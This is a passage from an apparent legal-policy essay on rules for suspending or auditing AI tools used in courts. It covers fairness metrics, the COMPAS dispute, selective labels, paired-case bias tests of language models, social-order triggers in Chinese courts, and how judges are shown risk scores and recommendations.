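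A court can remove the gap, but the groups will then differ in another way. If it wants a false positive rate of 10% in both groups and keeps the PPV at 60%, the tool can flag only 150 people in group A, of whom 90 reoffend. It then misses 77.5% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's. If the court wants both error rates to match group B's, the tool has to flag 240 reoffenders and 60 others in group A. Then 80% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, and a judge who treated all flags alike would be too hard on group B.

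The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, the tool never flags anyone wrongly, or the tool is useless because it never flags anyone correctly. The choice of measure also affects research findings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies which found that pretrial tools predict about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies reported worse results for defendants of colour. The review relied on predictive parity (equal predictive values), and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that comparing error rates might have given a different result.

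For decisions about detention, the false positive rate is the best place to start, because false positives are people who may lose their liberty over something they would not have done. A gap in this rate between groups may reflect a real difference in reoffending, in which case narrowing it would mean releasing more people who go on to commit crimes, quite possibly against their own neighbours. This is a strong objection if the base rates are right, but studies usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police are. If officers watch group A more closely, its recorded base rate rises even if both groups behave identically, and an equal PPV is then very weak evidence of equal treatment. A large gap is a good reason to make the court explain the tool, but not enough to condemn it.

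### The COMPAS dispute

This disagreement became public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica compared the scores with whether each defendant reoffended within two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low-risk.

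Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool was fair because defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica's own tables show a PPV of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, with base rates of 51% and 39%. These figures reproduce the false positive rates when put into the formula. If Black defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, their higher base rate alone would have given them a false positive rate of about 38%.

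A rule that only banned "unfair differences between racial groups" would not have settled the dispute, since each side could cite a measure that supported its position. The rule would also have needed to set a cut-off score above which the tool is treated as predicting reoffending. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as such predictions, and counting only high scores would have produced different error rates.

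### When nobody knows the outcome

The worked example assumed that the court knows what everyone went on to do, but real courts can't know this for the defendants they jail. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing and has little opportunity to commit a new crime, so bail decisions hide the outcomes the tool is supposed to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

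Detaining people hides whether they would have reoffended, which can make a large difference to the measured false positive rate. Suppose judges in the example release everyone the tool did not flag and detain half of those it did. In group B, they detain 100 flagged people and release the other 100, of whom 60 reoffend and 40 do not. Another 720 people, all unflagged, do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 40 out of 760, or 5.3%, if everyone in detention would have reoffended, and 140 out of 860, or 16.3%, if none of them would have. The same calculation for group A gives a range from 17.6% to 42.9%. The court can be sure that group A's rate is higher, but the gap could be anything from 1.4 to 37.6 percentage points. Leaving the detained people out of the calculation would give 17.6% for group A and 5.3% for group B, far below the true rates of 30% and 10%.

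*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally takes the same approach, considering every pattern of missing outcomes that the data allow. Narrowing the range requires extra assumptions or a favorable feature of the court. The simplest assumption is that detained people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. This assumption fails if judges detained people for reasons the score does not include, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

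Random assignment of cases offers a better way. A strict judge detains some people whom a lenient colleague would have released, so the lenient judge's cases show how such people behave after release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail decisions that used this method, though the study still required trying out several assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) shows how to use New York City bail data to set bounds on how defendants in each racial group would have behaved if judges had released everyone. A court that assigns cases at random could do the same for its own tool.

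*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that an evaluator can measure selection rates directly, so comparing them requires no outcome data. In the example, the tool flags 45% of group A and 20% of group B, and the court knows this on the day the scores come out. Such a gap is a useful early warning, but it combines differences that have a good legal reason with those that do not.

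Sometimes the evidence is missing because nobody collected it. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that Canada's federal prison service assessed him with five psychological and actuarial tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known of the concern for years but kept using the tools without researching it. Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including his equality claim, because the record did not show that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

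Ewert won on the point where he had to show only that the prison service had failed to check, and lost where he needed evidence of the error itself. The case concerned a Canadian statute, but drafters elsewhere face the same choice. A trigger that requires proof of a gap will not apply to a tool that nobody has tested on a minority, so a better clause treats the missing test as a reason to act.

### Testing a language model with paired cases

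A court can test a tool that suggests sentences, retrieves cases or drafts judgments by giving it the same case twice, changing only the defendant's group, and checking whether the answer changes. This test is useful because such tools do not predict an event, so they have no false positive rate. There is also no agreed correct answer to compare their output with, since lawyers can argue indefinitely about the right sentence or sum in damages.

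In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured unreasonable differential treatment using 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. For each of 65 attributes, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age, they rewrote the sentence in the judgment that stated it, producing 177,100 versions of the facts. They gave each version to the model in a separate query and compared the prison terms it proposed. They excluded cases where the attribute matters in law, such as the defendant's occupation when the charge is accepting bribes. Because they compared each case only with its own variants, differences between crimes could not distort the result.

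Changing an attribute altered the outcome in roughly one judgment in six. In 14 of the 15 models in the main test, more attributes had a statistically significant effect than chance would explain. Where household registration or the defendant's sex made a difference, the models tended to be harsher to people registered in the countryside and were generally more lenient to women. Both patterns match earlier research on human judges.

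Courts should be careful with these results. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and they are old by 2026 standards. Their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so no court should have used them for sentencing. The main result is also a count of the attributes that had a detectable effect. With enough cases, even a difference of a few days is detectable, so a trigger needs to be based on the size of the difference in months.

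Later studies found much smaller effects. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on short case descriptions, swapping names such as James Smith and Jamal Washington. In criminal cases, the decision changed in 3.7% of pairs. That is within the noise, because changing only punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym changed about 5% of decisions. The paper also tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on 200 pairs built from real COMPAS records. The decision changed in 7.5% of these pairs, with a margin of error from 4.6% to 12.0%, so this could also be noise. Changing the stated source of the risk assessment had a larger effect, at 14%, but this result comes from only 50 pairs.

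These are flip rates, which count changes in either direction. If half the changes favour Smith and half favour Washington, the model is unreliable but favours neither group. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses a measure that suits a trigger better. For each pair of texts that differ only in a name, it subtracts the result for the white name from the result for the minority name. It then averages these differences, so that random changes cancel out and a consistent disadvantage remains.

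The test can also mislead. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The advantage of being listed first among candidates was at least as large as any group difference they measured. One set of reworded questions seemed to show a large disadvantage for Black applicants, but it almost disappeared once they accounted for the Black and white names having been on different applications. They recommend asking the question in several formats, checking that the groups receive identical material, and planting a known bias to confirm that the test can detect it.

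The evidence does not show that newer models are safe for courts. Vohra and Ravikiran did not test court cases, and names were their only signal of race and gender. Hu and colleagues tested many more attributes on much longer documents and asked for a number of months, which can show smaller differences than a yes-or-no answer. The models may have improved, or the easier tests may have missed differences. A court can test its own tool on its closed files with the exact instructions its judges use. It should run each version several times and include control pairs that differ only in punctuation.

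If changing "rural" to "urban" in a file made no difference to the recommendation, that would rule out only part of the problem, because the defendant's job, address and school would stay the same. If the model recommends longer sentences for people who live in workers' dormitories, a test that changes only the registration will miss it. To find indirect discrimination, the court also has to compare recommendations across many real cases, after allowing for the offence, the criminal record and other legally relevant facts.

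### A specimen trigger clause

In the following clause, "operator" means the court office that runs the tool. The numbers are only illustrations, because no formula can determine how much inequality a court should tolerate.

1. **Groups.** The operator compares people by sex, ethnicity, nationality, disability and place of household registration. The court may add a group, but must do so before it sees the results for that group.
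2. **Measure.** For a tool that predicts an event, the operator compares false positive rates at the cut-off in use. If outcomes are missing, it reports the smallest and largest gap that the records allow. For a tool that suggests or drafts an outcome, it reports the average difference between paired cases that differ only in group, and between comparable real cases. It also reports how far the answer varies when it enters the same file repeatedly.
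3. **Threshold.** A pattern exists if the gap in false positive rates is at least 5 percentage points, or if the average difference in sentences or sums of money is at least 5%. The same applies if repeated runs of one file typically differ by more than 10%. In each case, chance must be an unlikely explanation under the court's audit rules.
4. **Accepted justifications.** The operator may show that a circumstance which the law allows judges to consider explains the difference, that the tool records this circumstance equally well for each group, and that no practical change would reduce the difference without making the tool clearly worse. Unequal base rates count as a justification only if the operator shows that unequal policing or record-keeping did not produce them. Agreement with past judgments, savings in time and the supplier's trade secrets do not count.
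5. **Burden of proof.** A judge or party who relies on this clause must show that the difference reaches the threshold, that missing outcomes make it impossible to tell, or that nobody has tested the tool on the group concerned. The operator must then prove a justification or supply the missing evidence within 60 days. If it does not, the trigger applies.

The burden falls on the operator because it has the data, and a defendant who had to prove the whole pattern would nearly always lose. *Towards Just AI* (Dou and Dou, 2025) observes that people who suspect discrimination by a judicial AI system struggle to find similar cases with different results and cannot see how the system reached its answer.

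Under the clause, the gap between groups A and B is 20 points, well over the threshold. The operator will answer that group A's base rate of "reoffending" is twice group B's. This answer will probably fail if "reoffending" means a new arrest and the police patrol group A's streets more heavily. It is stronger if "reoffending" means a missed hearing and the operator can show that the summonses arrived. When judges have detained half of the flagged defendants, the records are consistent with any gap from 1.4 to 37.6 points. The threshold lies inside that range, so the operator has 60 days to find better evidence.

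Some drafters will find the clause too sensitive, because almost any risk score will reach the threshold if base rates differ widely. They could count only the part of the gap that base rates do not explain under the formula, which would be 3.3 points in the example. The tool would then pass, but the court would have accepted the recorded base rates without asking where they came from.

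## Defining disturbance of social order

The social-order trigger depends on a forecast of how the public will react to unequal treatment. Under Chinese court policy, a broad range of reactions counts as bad, so leaving "disturbance of social order" undefined gives the person making the forecast a lot of freedom.

### What social order means in Chinese courts

*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains that Chinese courts are responsible for maintaining social stability and carrying out central policy, as well as settling disputes by legal rules. Most cases are routine and rarely bring these duties into conflict, but in a sensitive case a court has to consider the political and social effects of its ruling. *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023), a study of the policy documents behind the courts' digitisation,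 concludes that official policy values fair procedure mainly as a means to legitimacy, stability and convenience for users.

Drawing on that study, Lim and Akdemir write that Chinese courts and policymakers see bias as a collective problem that could cause discontent and weaken faith in the Communist Party and the state. On this view, unfair rulings harm the state as well as the defendant because they may lead to complaints, appeals or unrest.

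An appeal is a legal right, while a riot is a crime. If a rule counted both as disturbance, a court could switch off a tool because defendants had appealed. Just before their recommendation, Lim and Akdemir set an even lower threshold, "public dissatisfaction".

Some Chinese rules are just as broad. In December 2018 the Shandong High People's Court issued rules on how the province's courts report "major sensitive cases". A case qualifies if it attracts close public attention and may cause wide controversy or media hype. A case also qualifies if it involves a sensitive time, place or group of people and may lead to a mass incident (the official term for collective protest). Whether a case qualifies could therefore change from one month to the next. The *Opinion Regarding the Further Strengthening of Guidance Over Lawyers Handling Major Cases*, as a US government commission translated the title,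 makes Chinese lawyers report cases that involve social stability, cases with ten or more litigants, and cases in which they plan to argue that the defendant is not guilty.

### The four types of cases

The most detailed rules are in a guiding opinion that the Supreme People's Court issued in November 2021. It covers "four types of cases", which court leaders must supervise. Finder and Papagianneas (2022), in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases*, list them:

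- cases that are major, difficult, complex or sensitive;
- mass disputes, or cases of widespread public concern, that might affect social stability;
- cases whose outcome might conflict with judgments of the same court or a higher one;
- cases in which someone has reported the judge for breaking the law.

A case does not threaten stability just because it has many litigants. A traffic accident with many claimants, for example, usually carries little risk of unrest. A labour dispute may qualify as a threat if the workers are likely to protest after losing. A dispute over seized land may also qualify if the result would lead to more claims. A single murder or rape case can qualify because of public outcry.

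Once a court has flagged a case, a panel must hear it instead of a single judge. Court leaders may change the presiding judge, read the file, attend the hearing, ask the panel to reconsider, or send the case to a meeting of senior judges. They cannot directly replace the panel's decision. They must record what they do, but the parties' lawyers cannot see the record.

Lim and Akdemir write that AI recommendations receive additional scrutiny in these cases and that the superior court must be notified. Finder and Papagianneas's account of the rules doesn't fully support this. In their account, reporting to the higher court is one option open to court leaders, and software helps identify such cases and prompts leaders to supervise them. Finder and Papagianneas mention no special check on an AI tool's recommendations. The rules put more people in charge of a sensitive case but don't appear to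 give any of them power over the tool.

They may even discourage a judge from correcting a biased tool. Suppose a sentencing tool has learned its bias from the court's own judgments of the past three years. A judge who departs from the tool also departs from those judgments, so her case may need supervision.

### Whether unrest makes a difference unreasonable

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law does not support Lim and Akdemir's claim that unreasonableness depends partly on social order, and it is the only text they cite for it. Other texts do not support the claim either. Principle 4 of the 2022 Opinions forbids discrimination but does not mention public reaction. The Opinions forbid harm to social order separately, in principle 7, which does not mention discrimination. Under the 2021 guiding opinion, public concern determines who supervises a case, not whether two defendants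 received equal treatment.

The claim is more convincing as a description of how courts think. Papagianneas and Junius argue that in Chinese political doctrine the fairness of an outcome depends on how well it serves wider social and political goals. A judge trained in that tradition may well find a difference less reasonable when people are angry about it.

A drafter should still keep disturbance of social order out of the rule. Lim and Akdemir describe the discrimination that endangers stability as treatment that lacks a reasonable basis and results in public dissatisfaction. If a rule required both, it would allow a tool that added two months to every migrant's sentence as long as the migrants did not complain.

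### Reasons to act on public reaction

The best argument for a social-order trigger is speed. One tool can repeat an error in thousands of cases before anyone has usable statistics, while a protest may come within days. Suppose a risk score's actual false positive rates are 10% for one group and 15% for another, the same 5-point gap as in the specimen pattern clause. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a court needs outcomes for nearly 700 non-reoffenders in each group. If it counts reoffending over two years, as ProPublica did for COMPAS, it must wait at least two years after the scores for those outcomes.

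But this argument supports early signals in general, and unrest is a poor early signal because it shows that people are angry but doesn't reveal what the tool did. For a tool that suggests sentences, a court can learn much more within days by running paired cases through it.

Another argument concerns trust. Chinese courts suffered a serious credibility crisis around 2012, according to Papagianneas and Junius, and the party-state responded with years of reforms. If the public sees a tool recommend a lighter sentence for an official than for a clerk who took the same bribe, an audit published two years later may come too late to restore confidence. But the difference may have a legitimate reason, such as the official confessing when the clerk did not. A quick investigation with published findings helps whether or not the tool is at fault, while a quick suspension suggests a fault before anyone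 has found one.

There is also a practical reason to mention social order, since court leaders responsible for stability may respond faster to a warning about unrest than to one about false positive rates. Lim and Akdemir's reciprocal translation seems sensible here. It justifies mentioning social order in the rule, but not making it a ground for suspension.

### Reasons for caution

Unrest can follow a correct ruling. Shanghai's 206 System checks criminal evidence against set standards and flags gaps. If it correctly flags missing evidence in a notorious murder case and the panel acquits, people may riot even though the tool worked properly. Adding "unreasonable" to the trigger would exclude this case, but it would also make the trigger almost redundant. An unreasonable difference across many cases already satisfies the pattern trigger, and a judge can override the tool in a single bad case,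 so unrest would only be a reason to act faster.

The trigger could also reward threats. Papagianneas cites earlier research which found that litigants could successfully pressure Chinese courts by protesting, petitioning or merely threatening to do so. He adds that reforms under Xi Jinping have reduced how often officials press courts to appease the public. A social-order trigger would give litigants a new reason to apply such pressure, because a successful threat could change how a court handles every similar case.

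A trigger based on protest would not help people who cannot protest. Defendants in jail cannot march, and migrant workers may fear losing their jobs if they do. The pattern trigger protects these groups on paper, as defenders of the protest trigger can point out, but if a court has three people to review its tools and every protest goes to the front of the queue, they will wait unless the rule protects their place.

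The most serious objection is that whoever defines disorder decides whether a tool stays on. Under the 2021 guiding opinion, court leaders may extend their supervision to cases outside the four types where "otherwise necessary". A leader with an equally open-ended power over software could switch off a compensation tool because it proposed generous sums for seized land, or keep a biased tool running on the grounds that news of a suspension would cause unrest. Requiring leaders to record their interventions helps somewhat. Papagianneas reports that this duty makes them hesitate to intervene, but also that leaders in the surveyed courts avoided making the record. A definition based on events that anyone can count would make such misuse harder, whatever powers court managers hold.

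### The Sentencing Council in 2025

A public row over unequal treatment broke out in England and Wales in 2025, though it did not involve AI. On 5 March, the Sentencing Council, an independent body that writes guidelines for judges, published a revised guideline that was due to take effect on 1 April. Part of it dealt with pre-sentence reports, which assess why someone offended, what risk they pose and which sentences are available. Under the guideline, a report would "normally be considered necessary" for offenders in certain groups, including women and ethnic, cultural and faith minorities. In *Statement on pre-sentence reports (PSRs) in the revised Imposition guideline*, the Council's chairman, Lord Justice Davis (2025), cited evidence of disparities in sentencing as one reason for the list and added that a report does not indicate the sentence.

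Critics saw the list as unequal treatment. *Two Tier Justice* (2025), a paper by the think tank Policy Exchange, objected that white or male offenders would qualify only if they belonged to another listed group. Shabana Mahmood, the Lord Chancellor and minister responsible for the courts, asked the Council to reconsider. It refused on 27 March, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025).

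The Sentencing Council postponed the guideline on 31 March, the day before it was due to start. The Council's *Statement on the revised Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline* (2025) maintained that the guideline was "necessary and appropriate". The Council delayed it only because Mahmood was about to introduce a bill that would make the section on groups unlawful. She introduced it on 1 April, as she told the House of Commons in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill*. The bill became law on 19 June, according to the UK government's *New law to ensure fairness for all in court*. The Council set 1 September as the start date for an amended guideline.

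The dispute caused no riots, and it stopped the guideline only indirectly, through the threat of legislation. But the pause came 26 days after publication, before anyone could measure the guideline's effect on sentences. Both sides objected to unequal treatment, so the size of the dispute could not show which side was right. *A step backward* (2025), the charity Working Chance's response to the new Act, warned that judges would now pass sentence without being fully informed.

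The pause was also wider than the complaint, because the whole guideline was delayed for five months over a dispute about the list of groups. Women in Prison (2025), another charity, noted that the guideline had followed significant consultation. The government held no formal consultation on the bill because of the urgency, yet it made the emergency measure permanent by leaving out an expiry date, because it wanted the restriction to last. A court that suspends an AI tool under public pressure also risks stopping too much and never revisiting the question.

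Parliament has since written a similar test into law. Under section 20 of the *Sentencing Act 2026*, in force since 22 March 2026, new guidelines need the consent of the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary. Either may refuse only if they consider refusal necessary to maintain public confidence in the criminal justice system, and must give Parliament the reason. This test is better drafted than the social-order trigger because it names the people who decide and requires them to give reasons. But they don't have to show that the guideline is wrong or that public confidence has fallen.

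### Signals that a court can count

A court that wants early warning can count events that suggest the tool is at fault. The clearest sign is the same error in many cases, such as a bail score that counts missed hearings when the summons never arrived. The court can start a review when judges or clerks confirm the same error in five cases within 30 days. The threshold is low because software that makes a mistake in five files has probably made it in others. This method depends on somebody noticing the error and reporting it.

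A jump in successful appeals takes less vigilance to notice. Suppose a court makes 500 decisions a quarter with the help of a tool, and appeal courts normally overturn about ten of them. The number would reach 20 by chance in about one of every 300 quarters. If 1,000 courts checked every quarter, they would together have a dozen or so false alarms a year. That is acceptable if an alarm starts a review, but not if it switches off the tool. The court should count only successful appeals, because anyone can organise a wave of unsuccessful ones. This signal is slow, and it may fail completely if the appeal court uses the same tool and repeats the error.

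Complaints about one output can arrive sooner. The court should count the cases complained about, not the people complaining. A petition with 1,000 signatures about one defendant's sentence would count once, and objections from ten defendants in ten cases would count ten times. In China, litigants cannot easily make such complaints because they see only the final judgment. Lim and Akdemir suggest giving parties a summary of the key factors behind a recommendation and letting them object before the judge decides. Until courts do this, most useful complaints will have to come from judges and clerks.

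### A specimen clause on disorder

"Operator" has the same meaning as in the pattern clause, and the numbers are again only illustrations.

1. The operator starts a review within ten working days if judges or clerks confirm the same error in five cases within 30 days, if successful appeals reach twice their usual number in a quarter and chance is an unlikely explanation, or if complaints from ten cases within 30 days concern the same kind of output.
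2. Disorder means violence, the obstruction of a court or public place, or a specific and credible threat of either. Appeals, complaints, petitions, press reports and peaceful protests that obstruct nobody are not disorder.
3. If disorder concerns an identified output of the tool, the operator starts a review within two working days and publishes its first findings within ten.
4. Disorder is not evidence that a difference in treatment is unreasonable, and calm is not evidence that it is reasonable. Neither disorder nor the fear of it justifies suspending a tool, keeping it in use or withholding findings.
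5. Suspension requires a separate ground, such as the pattern trigger or a confirmed error that keeps recurring. Missing a deadline in paragraph 3 is not such a ground.
6. Whoever asks for a faster review must identify the output, the cases and the events in writing. A faster review does not postpone any other review.

Paragraph 5 prevents a crowd from causing a suspension just by shortening the operator's time to answer. The pattern trigger applies if the operator misses its 60-day deadline for answering. If disorder cut that deadline to ten days, the operator could miss it simply because it ran out of time.

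Suppose a crowd blocks the court entrance because the tool recommended two years for a senior official and five for a clerk in the same office who took an equal bribe. The operator runs the official's file again, changing only his rank to clerk. If the recommendation stays at two years, something else in the file probably explains the gap. The operator checks whether that reason is lawful and publishes what it finds. If the reason is lawful, the operator keeps the tool running. If the recommendation rises to five years, the operator repeats the test on other bribery files. A similar gap across those files would satisfy the pattern trigger. If the gap appears only in the official's case, the judge can override the recommendation.

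Ten days is enough time to check a risk score's inputs and compare how often it flags each group, but not to collect missing outcomes. In the meantime, judges can override the tool and the court can postpone hearings. Some court leaders will find ten days too slow when there is violence outside the building, but dealing with that violence is a job for the police.

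## Designing the override in a single case

The specimen clauses on patterns and disorder leave a single bad recommendation to the judge hearing the case, who can override it. Written rules protect that power, but the judge may still miss an error or override a sound recommendation for a poor reason. Both mistakes depend partly on how the court presents the tool. This section discusses the choices involved in presenting it, in roughly the order in which the judge meets them.

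### Whether to show the tool at all

A court could decide that judges do better without the tool. The best test of this was the first randomised field trial of a risk score with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial covered 1,891 cases and randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a bail score based on nine facts about the defendant. Judges who saw it followed its recommendations 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, but their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. This held for both sexes and across racial groups.

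Judges could follow 70% of the recommendations without being influenced by them, because a judge who would have released most of these people anyway will agree with most release recommendations. Only the comparison with the control group measures influence, and it could have missed a small effect. If half the cases were in each group and the outcome occurred in about 30% of them, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 6 percentage points.

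Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) later analyzed how the score would have performed without a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it made more errors than the unaided judges and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang came close to the opposite result when they studied a different bail algorithm, according to NBER's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They used the random assignment of cases to compare judges with the algorithm. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The study covered only 62 judges, so about six did better.

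Those few judges seem to have used information the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges also considered more than the score, but they tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little about misconduct before trial.

A court therefore can't assume that either its judges or its tool will perform better. It can find out by withholding the tool's output from judges in a random half of cases for a year. As long as nobody knows whether the tool helps, neither group of defendants is knowingly put at a disadvantage, though some lawyers will object that they are treated unequally. If the experiment shows no benefit, the court has little reason to show judges the output and can skip the remaining design choices.

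### Before or after a provisional view

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust an estimate toward the first number one sees, even if it is irrelevant. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before they proposed a sentence. Those who rolled the higher number proposed longer sentences. An AI tool's recommendation of 18 months is likely to have at least as much influence, since the judge has some reason to take it seriously.

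This is the main argument for making the judge write down a provisional view before she sees the output. The note also lets the court check afterwards whether the tool changed her mind.

But a judge's unaided first impression can also be wrong. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), an article on pretrial decisions, cites research showing that even highly qualified judges use mental shortcuts that can lead to systematic errors. A judge who has written down her first view may then defend it even when the tool is right.

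Field studies have found little sign that judges defer too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and they describe a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, the effect of risk scores on sentencing shrank over time. But nearly all this evidence comes from risk scores. The dice experiment may be a better guide to sentencing tools, which, unlike risk scores, give the judge a number of months.

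Evidence from China is scarce. In the Shenzhen procedure that Liu and Li describe, the judge decides before the model writes anything, which protects the outcome from anchoring on the model's draft. One property judge generated most of a judgment with one click, so she had this protection only if she had already made up her mind.

For any tool that suggests an outcome, it is worth having the judge write a one-line provisional view before she sees the suggestion. Asking for more would be unrealistic in a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes. Tools that retrieve similar cases need a different order, because the judge may need those cases to form a view at all. The software can show her the cases first and hold back the range of outcomes until she has written her provisional view.

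### A number, a band or a draft

A risk band hides which factors produced a defendant's score, as Kentucky's former bail checklist shows. The checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points, but court officers told the judge only whether the total was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 and above). A pending case added seven points, enough on its own to put a defendant in the moderate band. Another defendant could reach six points through an unverified address, no verified means of support, drug or alcohol abuse, and one missed traffic hearing. The judge heard "moderate" for both, although she might have good reason to treat them differently.

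A numerical score preserves more information than a label such as "high", but it can look more precise than it is. The most useful addition to either is a short list of the facts that raised the score most. A judge who sees "two missed hearings" on that list can ask whether the summonses arrived, which she wouldn't know to ask if she saw only a 7 or "high".

Since July 2020, Pennsylvania courts have had a sentencing tool that calculates a risk score from 0 to 18 but does not show it to the judge. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission reduced the display to a small box that reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to order a background report.

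For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about this tool, including 15 judges from five counties. Only two judges consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Some didn't know where on the form to look, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe their county had such a tool. Others saw no use for it. A report could take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks on a computer's advice. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but those who did were probably more interested in the tool than their colleagues. The commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

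Several of the judges supported other risk tools, and some wanted to see the risk level or the calculation behind it, so distrust of algorithms was not the main reason. When the commission removed the contested information, it also removed most of what a judge might have used or challenged.

Drafts are harder to override than scores because the recommendation is spread through the text. A judge may change the sum at the end but leave in a description of the facts that was written to support the original sum. The software should at least state the proposed outcome separately from the reasons for it.

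A judge using a chatbot chooses how much to hand over to it. In the largest experiment on this, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. Most received a legal assistant called JudgeGPT (unrelated to the survey of that name) and a course on using it. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a control group of 182 received only the general course. Judges trained to use the assistant sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those given the assistant and the general course sent about 25 more.

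Courts resolved about 6.3% more cases at the median share of trained judges, and appeals per resolved case hardly changed. This is encouraging, but the appeal rate is a weak measure of correctness, and it will take years to learn how many of these decisions higher courts reverse.

The chat logs are more relevant to override. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges handed over the substance, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an order without much guidance. A judge in this last group may have no view of her own with which to override the assistant. The specific training seems to have moved judges toward deciding first and then instructing the assistant. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models,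 which are now old. Better models make fewer mistakes, but judges may also be more tempted to hand over the decision to them.

### Whether following the tool is the default

On 8 June 2011, Kentucky began recommending release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate score. It made no recommendation for high scores. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the court officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

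Because judges already had access to the risk levels, the law lets researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change, using high-risk cases as the control group. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. After accounting for them, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in borderline cases to the recommendation alone.

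Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In the model, a judge demands money bail when

P(misconduct) × cost of a bad release > P(detention) × cost of detaining someone

P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant misses court or is rearrested after release without money bail. P(detention) is the chance that money bail keeps him in jail. Both costs are damage to the judge's own reputation. Suppose P(misconduct) is 20%, P(detention) is 50%, and misconduct after release damages her reputation five times as much as a detention. The expected damage is 0.2 × 5 = 1 if she releases him and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if she demands money, so she demands money. If the law recommends release, she can point to it when a released defendant misses court or is rearrested. If that cuts the damage from 5 to 2, the expected damage from release falls to 0.4 and she releases him, although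 nothing about the defendant has changed.

The same reasoning makes a default of detention dangerous, because a judge who releases someone against a recommendation takes more of the blame if that person commits a crime. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the risk assessment. A court that wants a default should set one only in favour of release.

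Even a default of release requires a policy choice about where to draw the line, which can't be derived from the score. Before the law, Kentucky's judges set no money bail in 32% of cases, while the new recommendation to do so covered 90%. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to draw the line below 4 points instead of below 14. Whoever sets such a line should publish it and explain it as a policy.

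The effect on the jail population was smaller than the effect on bail decisions. In the first months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020). But the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail rose only from 63% to 67% (American Constitution Society, 2018). One likely reason is that many of those who no longer had to pay bail would have managed to pay it anyway. The median judge also overrode the default about two-thirds of the time.

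*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), an earlier analysis of 383,080 bail decisions about male defendants by 563 judges, found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white ones. Among low-risk defendants, most of the new racial gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the default more often. Among moderate-risk defendants, a gap that had not existed before the law remained even when the same judge decided cases for Black and white defendants in the same month. Albright tentatively suggests that judges may interpret the same "moderate" rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

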